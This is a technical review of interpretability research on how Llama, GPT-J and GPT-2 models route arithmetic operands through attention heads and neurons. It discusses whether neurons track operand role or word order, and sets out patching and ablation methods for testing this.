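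In Llama-3-8B, the operand labels are also less stable across formats than the result labels. Compared with symbols, the number of operand labels is 18% lower in code and 20% higher in word problems, while the number of result labels changes by no more than 3%. This could be because some neurons respond to different things when the format changes, or because a few neurons cross the 0.6 threshold.

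Naganna and colleagues also checked whether each neuron had the same label families (broad types such as "operand range" or "result modulo") in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, the families matched exactly for 53.9% of shared neurons in addition, 23.5% in subtraction, 20.1% in multiplication and 24.8% in division, an average of 30.6%. These figures are far above chance, which was 5.2% for addition and 0.9% for subtraction. Partial agreement was much more common. The average overlap between a neuron's families in two formats was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

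Even perfect agreement would not show that a neuron follows role, because the families merge the two operands. "Operand range" covers any range of either operand. For example, a neuron might respond to first numbers between 200 and 250 in symbols, and to second numbers between 0 and 50 in word problems. It would be in the same family in both.

Changing the format of a prompt does not by itself reverse the operands. "John has 226 cookies. He gave Jane 68 cookies" mentions the minuend first, just as "226 - 68 =" does. Naganna and colleagues do not separate their results by order of mention, so a neuron that tracks an operand's role and one that tracks its order could both look stable in their data. Their findings establish that many neurons are shared between formats, but not which operand those neurons would follow if the order changed.

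### Rewording and the "All for One" subgraph

Mamidanna and colleagues tested rewording by restricting how information reaches the final token. In their All-for-One subgraph of Llama3-8B, the final token can collect operands only in layers 15 and 16. They found the subgraph using symbolic sums, then tested it on five other kinds of prompt. The figures for the subgraph are percentages of the prompts that the full model answers correctly.

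| Wording | Full model, A + B | Subgraph, A + B | Full model, A - B | Subgraph, A - B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96.2% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| "The sum (difference) of A and B is" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same as a question and answer | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| "If you add (subtract) A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Word problem | 99.8% | 0.5% | 99.4% | 2.0% |
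| Python | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.0% |

In the question format of the short verbal prompts, A is at position 7 from the start, whereas it was always at position 1 in the symbolic prompts. The subgraph still works, so attention in layers 15 and 16 can evidently retrieve operands from new positions. If L16H21 is still the head that carries A, it isn't tied to position 1. But Mamidanna and colleagues identified the important heads on symbolic prompts, so a different head could carry A when the wording changes.

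These results don't separate role from order, because A comes before B in every template.

However, one of the templates, "If you subtract A to B, you will get", is odd because English speakers subtract one number *from* another, and "subtract 90 from 20" means 20 - 90. Mamidanna and colleagues treat the prompt as A - B, so for 90 and 20 the expected answer is 70. The full model gives the expected answer every time.

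The prompts include only problems with a non-negative A - B, and at least three ways of reading the sentence lead to 70, so this answer doesn't establish that the model takes the first number as the minuend. The model could compute 90 - 20. It could read "to" as "from", compute 20 - 90 and drop the minus sign, which is a common error in pretrained models. Or it could ignore the grammar and subtract the smaller number from the larger one. In the second case, A is the subtrahend, and the prompt is a reversed one with its operand roles mislabeled.

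The subgraph does a little worse here than on the other short verbal subtractions. The difference is weak evidence about the subgraph because the sentence is ungrammatical and the model may interpret it differently on different prompts. A proper reversed prompt would be "If you subtract B from A, you will get", which has the same expected answers and no ambiguity.

### The same neurons with different routes

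The collapse on code and word problems is interesting when compared with the results of Naganna and colleagues. In Llama3-8B, symbols, code and word problems share many late neurons, but the routes that suffice for symbols almost completely fail for the other two.

In the code prompt "a = 90; b = 20; print(a - b)", for example, the model may pass the value 90 to the "a" inside the brackets, where the final token reads it. The subgraph can't do this, because its averaging step removes the value from that "a" and its later layers can't put it back. In a word problem, the number 90 might similarly pass through "cookies" or a full stop. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra components to understand such prompts, which is compatible with this account.

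Naganna and colleagues left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the two sets of results do not conflict. The final token can receive the operands by different routes and process them with the same neurons.

If so, a label that is correct in one format may be wrong in another. For example, a neuron might read whatever L16H21 writes. When the problem is written in symbols, that head might select the first number, which would make this an order neuron. In code, a different head might write in a similar direction but select its number by following the variable names, so the neuron would follow the minuend. A researcher therefore needs to run the two-by-two design within each format.

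Other evidence suggests that some of the routing does carry over between formats. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMA2-7B, an older model that writes its answers one digit at a time. They compared prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and patched the output of one head at a time. Fewer than 5% of heads had a large effect. Patching L12H22, which had one of the largest effects, lowered the logit of the correct answer by 14%. This head and L13H11 attend mainly to the two numbers, while L14H2 and L11H8 attend mainly to the operator.

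Zhang and colleagues then tested formats they hadn't used to find the heads, including short word problems, decimals and sentences about how many years a war lasted. L13H11 still attended mainly to the operands. Accuracy on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, was 34.7% and fell by 22.9 percentage points when they knocked out the key heads. When they searched from scratch on the harder word problems in GSM8K, 60% of the key heads they found were the same as before.

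These heads are evidently useful in many formats, but they may not be enough on their own. The findings are therefore compatible with the All-for-One subgraph's failure on word problems, even without appealing to the difference between the models.

The original and altered prompts contain the same numbers, so patching a head that always copied them in the same way would have no effect. Patching L12H22 has a large effect, so its output must depend on the words around the numbers. This would be true of a head that selects operands by role, but also of one that attends less to numbers when there is nothing to calculate.

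L12H22 and L13H11 can't be used to determine whether operand heads follow role or order, because each attends to both numbers, whereas Llama3-8B has a separate main head for each. The subtraction templates, from "A minus B equals to" to "What is the difference of A and B?", also always put the minuend first, so role and order never differ.

### Six months after August

The published experiment that comes closest to varying operand role and order independently uses questions about dates and times. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" and "It is currently 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?" Each question has a starting point and an offset, the amount to add. The offset comes first in the month question and second in the hour question.

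The model seems to answer both by ordinary addition. For August it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the final token's stream from this question into a prompt such as "a + b =", the model tended to answer 14.

Removing 28 neurons in layer 18 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, and all but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28. Plots of each neuron's activations, with the starting point on one axis and the offset on the other, showed similar patterns for months, weekdays and hours. If a neuron tracked the order of the inputs rather than their roles, its pattern should have turned by 90 degrees between months and hours, because the two inputs swap places in the sentence.

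A similar pattern in months and hours is evidence against a simple order rule only for neurons that treat the two inputs differently. If a neuron depends only on the sum, its pattern looks the same after a swap. About 17 of the 28 neurons treat the inputs differently. Neuron 8887, for example, multiplies two readings of the stream. On questions about hours, one reading responds to starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the other to offsets that leave remainder 1 on division by 5, such as six hours.

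This isn't yet evidence that a neuron represents an operand's role, because the two operands also differ in type. The starting point is a month or a clock time, and the offset is a number word. A neuron could distinguish "August" from "six" by type without representing which is the starting point. This cue is missing in "226 - 68 =", where both operands are plain numbers. On plain addition, all 28 neurons responded to both operands.

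In these experiments, attention moves the offset to the final token at layer 15, although the offset is the first input in some questions and the second in others. This hints that layer 15 does not always bring the second operand, which is what L15H13 brings in symbolic sums. But a different head in layer 15 could be moving the offset.

All of these questions involve addition. Feucht and colleagues didn't study questions such as "What month is four months before July?", where exchanging the operands would change the answer. Comparing that question with "July minus four months is" would reverse the order of the operands while keeping their roles in the subtraction the same, although one operand would still be a month and the other a number.

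### Accuracy in the two orders

A reversed format is useful only if the model can solve problems written in it. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* reversed the operands using only symbols, testing eight pretrained models on -b + a as well as a - b, so that "226 - 68" became "-68 + 226". This changes the order of the operands but keeps the answer and, on the natural reading, their roles.

Accuracy depended on the sign of the answer, not the order of the operands. On a - b, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were close to perfect on positive answers and below 5% on negative ones, and -b + a showed the same pattern. Reversing the operands alone therefore doesn't seem to confuse the models, so "-68 + 226 =" is a practical prompt for recording neurons. It also ends in the same token as the standard format.

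The plus sign in "-68 + 226 =" is a weakness because the model may treat the problem as an addition with one negative number, in which case 68 is an addend and there is no subtrahend. A change in a neuron's response could then come from the different operation rather than the new operand order. Using this prompt together with "subtract 68 from 226 =" would help, because the two have the same operand order but different operators.

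Negative answers are much less of a problem for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Llama-3-8B got 8.1% of them right before this training and 91.4% after it. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the untuned model's accuracy only to 31.5%. With an instruction-tuned model, all four cells of the design could therefore contain mostly correct answers. The neurons would need new labels first, since the further training may have changed them.

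Unequal accuracy between formats can distort the comparison even when every answer is positive. Naganna and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B solved 21.0% of their multiplication problems in symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code. A neuron may look weaker in a harder format only because the model fails there more often.

The usual remedy is to keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as Naganna and colleagues did when they searched for neurons. But this filtering can itself create a difference between formats. Suppose a model can solve reversed prompts such as "subtract 68 from 91 =" but usually fails when the numbers are above 200. After filtering, the reversed format would contain few large numbers, so a neuron tuned to minuends between 200 and 250 would hardly ever be active in it. If its activity were averaged over each format, the neuron would seem to work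 only in the standard format. It is safer to keep a pair of numbers only if the model solves it in every format, to report how many pairs this removes, and to repeat the analysis on all the prompts.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model understood the word order. If all the answers are positive, a model that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger will score 100% in both formats. Before using a reversed format to classify neurons, a researcher should check that the model gives different answers to "subtract 68 from 226" and "subtract 226 from 68".

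The last common problem is that prompts may end in different tokens. Nikankin and colleagues record at an equals sign, while the verbal prompts of Mamidanna and colleagues end in a space. The neuron's input includes the final token's vector, so changing that token can raise or lower the neuron's activation on every prompt. If the two formats end differently, this shift appears as an interaction in the two-by-two design. It can also hide a role effect by lowering the input so much that the neuron is never active.

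Adding an equals sign to the verbal prompt gives both formats the same last token but may produce a sentence that the model has rarely seen. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* ends all its prompts with the opening of a box for the answer. Using an ending like this in both formats would keep the final token and the task the same while allowing the order of the operands to vary.

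## Patching attention outputs to trace what a neuron reads

Heatmaps in two formats can show whether a neuron follows the minuend or the first-mentioned number, but not how that number reached the neuron. An attention head may have selected it, in which case the neuron would respond to the other operand if the head passed that one on instead. To test this, a researcher has to change one head's output without intervening elsewhere in the model.

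### Changing one operand through one head

The experiment needs two prompts that differ in a single operand, such as a base prompt, "226 - 68 =", and a source prompt, "91 - 68 =". It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt. Save every head's output at the equals sign and the neuron's activation there.
2. Run it on the base prompt. Record the neuron's activation and the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 23.
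3. Run the base prompt again, but replace one head's output at the equals sign with the saved one. Let everything after it run normally, and record the same quantities.

If $a_{\text{base}}$, $a_{\text{source}}$ and $a_{\text{patched}}$ are the neuron's activations in the three cases, the head's share of the effect is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}}.$$

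Suppose the neuron responds to first numbers between 200 and 250, and its activation is 8 on the base prompt and 0 on the source prompt. If the patch lowers the activation to 2, then $R = 0.75$, and this head accounts for most of the neuron's response to the first number. The ratio is unstable when the neuron responds almost equally to both prompts, so each pair should include one number inside the range it responds to and one outside. A second source prompt, such as "226 - 31 =", tests the second number in the same way.

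It also helps to record the model's answer, because a patch can change the activation of a neuron that has little influence on the output. Llama3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 patched runs per pair of prompts, but each run gives the activations of every neuron.

Patching a single head can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. If a second head also carries the first operand, the final token receives both 91 and 226. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. It also constructs examples where such activations switch on a hidden pathway and produce the behaviour the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result that patching estimates contain interaction effects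 that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. It therefore helps to compare a large change, such as 226 to 91, with a smaller one that still takes the number out of the neuron's range.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automatically measures how far a patched activation is from the average of normal activations, scaled by how much normal activations usually vary, and flags distances above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the prompts, and as harmless otherwise.

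The cutoff of 2 looks much too low for this purpose. For normally distributed vectors, the average squared distance from the mean equals the number of dimensions. A head in Llama3-8B produces 128 numbers before its output matrix, so a typical unpatched activation would be about 11 from the mean. A better cutoff would be based on the distances of unpatched activations that were not used to estimate the mean.

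### Direct and indirect effects

In Llama3-8B, attention head L16H21 carries the first operand. When patching its output changes a layer 20 neuron's activation, the neuron may have read that output directly, or MLPs in layers 16 to 19 may have read it and passed on something they computed from it. The patch measures the *total effect*, which includes both routes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for heads that affect the model's output, and uses path patching to resolve it.

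*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes path patching from a sender head to a chosen receiver. The method first runs the base prompt with the sender patched and all other heads frozen at their base outputs, and saves the value that reaches the receiver. A final run patches only the receiver, using the saved value. The change in the output measures the importance of that path.

This version recomputes the MLPs after the patch, so a route from the head through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. Zhang and colleagues also allowed routes through MLPs in their study of LLaMA2-7B. That works for finding which heads have effects that don't pass through other heads, but finding which neurons read a head's output also requires freezing the MLPs between the head and the neuron.

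With everything in between frozen, the calculation is simple. Let $o$ be the head's output at the final token, $w$ the neuron's input weights and $s$ the normalisation scale, which stays fixed. The direct effect on the neuron's input is

$$\Delta u = \frac{w \cdot (o_{\text{source}} - o_{\text{base}})}{s}.$$

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so it has two such numbers. If the neuron is in the same layer as the head, no other component comes between them, so the total and direct effects are the same apart from any change in normalisation. The distinction matters more for neurons in later layers.

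Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, measured both kinds of effect in GPT-J. They patched its 448 attention heads at the final token and found that 20 of them accounted for 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. They classified 11 of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, as heads that carry operands, because they had little direct effect on the answer and later MLPs used their output. Another five wrote the sum directly to the output, and four did some of both.

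The MLPs showed a similar division, with neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly reading the operands and those in layers 19 to 27 mainly reading a representation of the sum. A neuron in the later group would respond to patching either operand, since changing either changes the sum. A large total effect from one operand head is therefore not enough to classify a neuron as an operand neuron.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark put both operands in one category, so their classification does not show which heads carry the first number and which carry the second. They also could not determine exactly how the MLPs turn two operands into a sum.

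### What a head copies and where it looks

Replacing a head's whole output changes two things at once, what the head copies and where it looks. If $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ the value it takes from there, the change in its output is

$$o_{\text{source}} - o_{\text{base}} = W_O \sum_j \left[\alpha_j^{\text{base}}\,\Delta v_j + \Delta\alpha_j\, v_j^{\text{base}} + \Delta\alpha_j\,\Delta v_j\right],$$

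where $\Delta$ means source minus base. The first term is the effect of copying different content from the same tokens. The second is the effect of looking at different tokens, and the third appears only when both change.

When only the first number changes, from 226 to 91, a head that always attends to the first number should produce almost nothing but the first term. This confirms that the head carries the number but doesn't show how the head finds it. Researchers can study that by patching the query at the final token or the keys at the operands while leaving the values unchanged.

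The prompts "subtract 68 from 226 =" and "From 226 subtract 68 =" make a good pair for patching queries and keys. If each word and number is one token, the prompts have the same length and their numbers are at the same positions, so patching a query or key from one prompt into the other doesn't change its position. Suppose a head attends to the minuend in both. The model may mark 226 as the minuend at its own token, in which case the keys would carry that information. Or it may work out at the final token which position holds the minuend, in which case the query would carry it. The table shows what the head should attend to in "subtract 68 from 226 =" after a patch from the other prompt.

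| How the head finds its operand | No patch | Patch the query | Patch both operands' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys mark the minuend | 226 | 226 | 68 |
| The query specifies the minuend's position | 226 | 68 | 226 |
| The head always takes the first-mentioned number | 68 | 68 | 68 |

In the second column of patches, the head attends to 68 because the position of 68 now has the key that 226 had in the source prompt. It still copies the value 68. A mixture of the first two mechanisms would divide attention between the numbers.

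*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) studied a two-layer model that supplies position information to queries and keys but never to values, so position affects only where a head attends and never enters the residual stream. In Llama 3, position information can enter the residual stream, so it is still worth patching the values separately.

Matching attention patterns does not necessarily reproduce all of a neuron's input. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) examined how models retrieve an answer from a passage. Forcing all the heads to use attention patterns from another prompt preserved the heads' direct contributions to the output, but the MLPs contributed much less than usual. Similarly, if an operand neuron responds weakly to a query or key patch, it may also depend on information that reaches it another way.

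### Patching only part of an output

Researchers sometimes replace only one direction in a head's output, hoping to isolate the part that carries an operand. This can create an effect that replacing the full output would not.

Suppose the attention output has two coordinates. The first coordinate equals the first operand, but no later component reads it. The second is always zero, but a neuron would respond if it weren't. The output is (91, 0) for a prompt that begins with 91 and (226, 0) for one that begins with 226. Patching only the diagonal direction, in which both coordinates rise together, from the second prompt into the first adds half the difference of 135 to each coordinate, which gives (158.5, 67.5). The neuron responds to the 67.5, and the researcher concludes that it reads the first operand along the diagonal. Replacing the entire output would give (226, 0), and the neuron would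 not respond.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can succeed in this way through a dormant parallel pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice. The disagreement matters less for whole-head patches, because every coordinate of the patched output comes from a real run. Anyone who patches a subspace should also patch the whole output and be suspicious if the subspace patch has the larger effect.

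A larger effect is not always an illusion, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's vector at a number with an approximation that keeps only the number's size and its place in several repeating cycles. When the model had to give the number's remainder after division by 2, the approximation raised the correct answer's logit by 1.11, compared with 0.98 for the original vector. The approximation could have had a slightly larger effect because it removed irrelevant variation.

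### A route is not a role

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists correlated variables among the main risks of patching, since one patch can replace several of them together. In the standard format, the minuend is also the first-mentioned number and the number three tokens from the end, so a patch to L16H21 changes all three variables. If the neuron responds, there is a route from that number through that head to the neuron. The result would be the same whether the head selects the number by its role, order of mention or position.

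Repeating the experiment in the reversed format separates role from order. Both operands in the base prompt should be in the neuron's preferred range, because otherwise the neuron might already be inactive and show no effect when its operand changes. For a neuron whose preferred range is 200 to 250, a suitable base prompt is "subtract 210 from 226 =". The source prompt "subtract 210 from 294 =" changes only the minuend, "subtract 91 from 226 =" changes only the subtrahend, and all three prompts have positive answers.

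Suppose that in the standard format the neuron responded to the first number through L16H21. The possible results in the reversed format are:

| What changes the neuron | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| The minuend, through L16H21 | The head selects the minuend, and the neuron follows role because of it |
| The subtrahend, through L16H21 | The head selects by order or position, and so the neuron does too |
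| The minuend, through another head | The neuron follows role, but its input takes a different route in each format |
| Neither operand, through any single head | The neuron isn't reading an operand here, or several heads carry the same one |

Without the patch, the first and third results would look identical, because the neuron follows the minuend in both formats either way. But they suggest different expectations for a third format. If L16H21 itself selects minuends, we have some reason to expect it to do so again. If separate heads happened to supply the minuend in the first two formats, the model might use neither of them in the third.

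### Single-operand patches in GPT-NeoX-20B

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one part. For example, the base prompt was "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", one source prompt changed only the second operand to 93, and another changed only the operator to a minus sign. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time at the final token and measured the probabilities of the base and source answers.

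Changing the operator in layer 14 reduced the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. The effects in different layers suggest that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the operands and operator to the final token. The experiment tests layers rather than heads and records only answers, so it narrows the search for operand heads but doesn't connect any of them to a neuron.

In their separate logit lens analysis, predictions of the two operands exclude each other in 64% of cases (66% for subtraction). The same data suggest that the logit lens often misses operands.

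On the larger subtraction problems, the first operand was the top prediction after some attention layer in 43% of prompts, and the second in 32%. These groups may overlap, so in at least 25% of prompts neither operand was ever the top prediction. The model answered 95% of the problems correctly, so it answered at least 20% correctly without either operand ever being the top prediction.

The logit lens also gives different timings from patching. In the larger addition problems, the plus sign became a consistent top prediction only at layer 37, whereas patching had shown that operator information matters at layer 14.

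### Digit groups and the arrival of each operand

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues patched neurons rather than attention, but first had to find out when operand information reaches the final token. Their prompts contain a worked example followed by a new problem, such as "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". They then tested each group of neurons (for the units, tens or hundreds) on 200 pairs of problems that differed in one operand.

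The table gives the rise in the probability of the intended answer for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points. The intended answer is the one in which only the group's own digit changes.

| Operation | Operand that changed | Units group | Tens group | Hundreds group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First | 30.2 | 22.7 | 38.4 |
| Addition | Second | 30.9 | 22.8 | 45.6 |
| Subtraction | First | 28.9 | 14.4 | 32.3 |
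| Subtraction | Second | 28.5 | 14.4 | 36.3 |

These effects are large, but the groups are not fully separate. In addition problems where the second operand changed, patching the units group reduced the probability of the original answer by 78.9 points. The intended answer gained only 30.9 of those points, and an answer that took both the tens and units digits from the source problem gained another 10.6. Baeumel and colleagues also report each group's results at the selection threshold that worked best, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would on new data.

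The results are similar for both operands, but individual neurons may still respond to only one, because a group could contain separate neurons for each.

To find the layer at which operand information arrives, Baeumel and colleagues patched each attention layer's output from a source problem into a problem that differed in one operand, and looked for a sharp rise in the likelihood of the source problem's answer.

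| Model | Operation | First operand arrives | Second operand arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Addition and subtraction | Layer 16 | Layer 15 |
| Llama-3-70B | Addition and subtraction | Layer 39 | Layer 39 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | Layer 17 | Layer 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | Layer 19 | Layer 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Addition | Layer 28 | Layer 28 |

The result for Llama-3-8B agrees with the layers of its two main operand heads. Attention in layer 16 delivers the first operand of the new problem, which is the fourth number in these prompts, so the layer cannot simply be selecting the first number or the token at position 1. It could be selecting the first operand of the latest problem, or the number three tokens back. The patch covers the whole layer, so L16H21 may not be the head responsible.

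Yan used a different patch that also helps show when operand information moves to the final token. After a chosen layer, Yan replaced the vectors at every token except the last with those from another problem, then checked whether the model gave the other problem's answer. If the final token hasn't yet read the operands, it will read the new ones. Once it has all the information it needs, the patch should make no difference. Yan changed the whole problem, but using pairs that differ in one operand would show when the model no longer needs that operand's token.

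### Second-operand neurons by default

The one-layer gap between the two heads in Llama-3-8B creates another confound. Attention comes before the MLP within each layer, so a neuron in layer 15 can read the second operand, which L15H13 has just brought, but not the first, because L16H21 hasn't run yet. The neuron may therefore look like a second-operand neuron whatever its weights are.

Neuron 425 in layer 15 is a possible example. Baeumel and colleagues describe it as responding when the second operand ends in 2. Its heatmap would look the same if it responded to *any* number ending in 2 and the second operand were the only number available.

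The simplest check is to keep the second operand fixed, vary the first and record every neuron in layer 15. If almost none of them change, the first operand isn't available for them to read, and calling one of them a second-operand neuron doesn't distinguish it from the others. The researcher should also compute selectivity indices for random directions in the residual stream. If these directions favour the second operand as strongly as the neurons do, the selectivity comes from what the stream contains.

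To test whether neuron 425 can respond to the first operand, a researcher can move L15H13's attention from "68" to "232" in "232 - 68 =", leaving the head's values and output weights unchanged. The neuron should normally be inactive on this problem because 68 doesn't end in 2. If it becomes active, it responds to a number ending in 2 that arrives through L15H13, and "second operand" describes only where that head usually attends. If it stays inactive, the vector at "232" may lack something the head normally copies from the second operand, or the neuron may depend on another head. The researcher can distinguish these explanations by patching in L15H13's output from a problem whose second operand ends in 2, which should activate the neuron if it depends on this head.

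Another option is to insert the output of L16H21 one layer early. This test is less natural because the two heads generally write in different directions and layer 15 neurons don't normally receive output from a layer 16 head. If a neuron didn't respond, the result would be hard to interpret.

Repeating the arrival experiment on "subtract 68 from 226 =" would show whether layer 15 brings in the subtrahend (68) or the second-mentioned number (226). In Llama-3-70B, by comparison, both operands arrive in layer 39, so if neurons in that layer respond more strongly to one operand, the absence of the other cannot be the reason.

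Nikankin and colleagues label neurons only from layer 16 onwards, when both operands have arrived, so this explanation does not apply directly to their labels, though a weaker version might. By layer 16, the layer 15 MLP has already processed the second operand and added its results to the residual stream, while the first operand has only just arrived. Neurons in layer 16 may therefore have more information about the second operand to read. Path patching from L15H13 to those neurons, with and without the route through the layer 15 MLP, would measure how much this earlier processing matters.

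### Removing a head and measuring neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, measured how intervening on one head affects particular neurons in Llama-7B. They set all of the head's parameters to zero instead of patching its output from another prompt. Removing a head reduced overall accuracy on two-digit problems by 10 percentage points or more for only three of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing head 22 in layer 17 had the largest effect, reducing accuracy from 96.8% to 42.9% in addition and from 94.4% to 72.3% in subtraction.

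They then ran "3+5=" with and without this head and looked for the neurons whose contribution to the answer fell most. The coefficient in the table is the neuron's activation, which multiplies its output vector.

| Neuron | Coefficient in the full model | Coefficient without the head | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5769 in layer 19 | 3.79 | 1.28 | 66% |
| 7164 in layer 25 | 8.44 | 2.08 | 75% |
| 3696 in layer 28 | 6.21 | 0.95 | 85% |

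All three neurons promote words or symbols for eight. Across one-digit addition and subtraction, the coefficients of the ten most affected neurons fell by an average of 77.1%, and those of the top 50 by 60.4%. These falls are large partly because Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons whose contributions fell. A separate test provides more convincing evidence. Zeroing the top 50 neurons reduced accuracy by 96.0%, while keeping them and zeroing all the others from layer 17 onwards reduced it by only 7.8%.

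The experiment shows that these neurons depend on the head, but not that they read it directly. Yu and Ananiadou found that the neuron in layer 19 helps activate the two later ones, so some of the fall in layer 28 must be indirect. Path patching could separate the direct and indirect effects.

The result also does not show which operand, if either, the head carries. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the head stores parameters for remembering one-digit sums, but a head that carried only the 3 or only the 5 could produce the same drops, because neurons that recognise a sum of eight need both numbers. Replacing the head's output with its output from "4+5=" would be more informative than removing it. If the head carries the first number, this should make neurons for nine more active and neurons for eight less active, while using its output from "3+6=" should have little effect.

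The same procedure gave weaker results in GPT-J. Removing head 9 in layer 13 lowered the coefficients of the most affected neurons in subtraction by an average of 17% to 29%, depending on how many neurons were included. Yu and Ananiadou caution that zeroing a component, adding noise to it and replacing its output can give different results.

### Backup heads

A small effect from removing or patching one head may also mean that other heads can compensate for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had identified three main heads for the task and eight backups. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). When the three main heads were removed first and the others were ranked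 by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) expresses this compensation, called self-repair, as

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}.$$

If a head directly contributes 3 to the correct answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1, other components have made up the remaining 2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises several explanations, including backup heads, changes in normalisation, and later MLPs that normally erase part of what earlier components write. It argues that much of this opposition exists in the intact model, so some components that seem to compensate for a head's removal were already counteracting the head and now have less to counteract.

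Recording a neuron avoids some of this problem. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no other head can react to a patch of L16H21 before the neurons in layer 16 read its output. Self-repair in later layers could hide the patch's effect on the answer, but not on those neurons.

Patching a single head doesn't help if another head also carries the same operand. To find such a head for the first operand, a researcher can keep L16H21 patched while patching every other head in turn from the same source prompt. If the neuron responds only when two heads both carry the new number, both are part of its route, and the reversed-format experiment has to test them as a pair.

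## Role and word order in sentence tasks

Researchers have varied role and word order independently for names and nouns in sentences, but not yet for operand neurons. More than once, a component or vector that seemed to encode a role turned out to encode mainly position in the text.

### Two name orders in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild*, the source of the path patching method described earlier, studies how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the repeated subject, and the right answer is Mary, the indirect object (the person who receives something), so the task is called *indirect object identification*.

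The dataset has 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders. The recipient comes first in "Mary and John … John gave" and second in "John and Mary … John gave". This crosses role with order of mention, as the four subtraction prompts do, so a model that always predicted the first-mentioned name would be right only half the time. GPT-2 small gave the recipient a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the average difference was 3.56.

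Several late attention heads, the *name movers*, attend to a name from the final token and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads, the *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), attend mainly to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries, which keeps them from attending to the wrong name. When the researchers patched this path, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The four heads therefore appear to mark which name has the role of subject.

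Their output could identify John in two ways. A *token signal* would carry the name itself, and a *position signal* would carry the place where John was first mentioned. In a normal run, both signals always identify the same person. To separate them, the researchers patched the four heads' outputs from other sentences into the original one. In the table, the original is the Mary and John sentence above, and Alice and Bob stand for random names. A positive number means that the model still rates Mary as more likely than John.

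| Sentence that supplies the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its first mention | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | first | -0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | unrelated | first | -1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | first | -3.16 |

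Moving the repeated name's first mention from second place to first lowers the logit difference by 4.63 on average. Changing the repeated name from John to Mary lowers it by only 1.98. The two effects nearly add up. If $P$ is 1 for the original position and -1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and -1 for the other name, the logit difference is roughly

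$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

with an average error of 7% of the baseline.

The fourth row is the most informative. John is the repeated subject there, as in the original sentence, so a signal that encoded only the subject's name would not change the answer. But the model switches its answer to John, because the patched outputs steer the name movers away from the first-mentioned name, which is Mary in the original sentence.

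The S-inhibition heads need to attend very little to the first "John" to do this. Earlier heads, active at the second "John", attend back to the first one or to the token just after it, and the S-inhibition heads pass on those heads' output. Patching the earlier heads from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop produced by patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% when the sentences had different names in the same positions.

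The model identifies the subject by finding the repeated name, but the signal it then sends to the final token mostly indicates a position in the sentence. Computing that signal requires information about role, yet its content changes when the two names swap places. If every sentence had put the recipient first, the signal would have been nearly the same in all of them, and calling it a "subject signal" would have fitted the data just as well.

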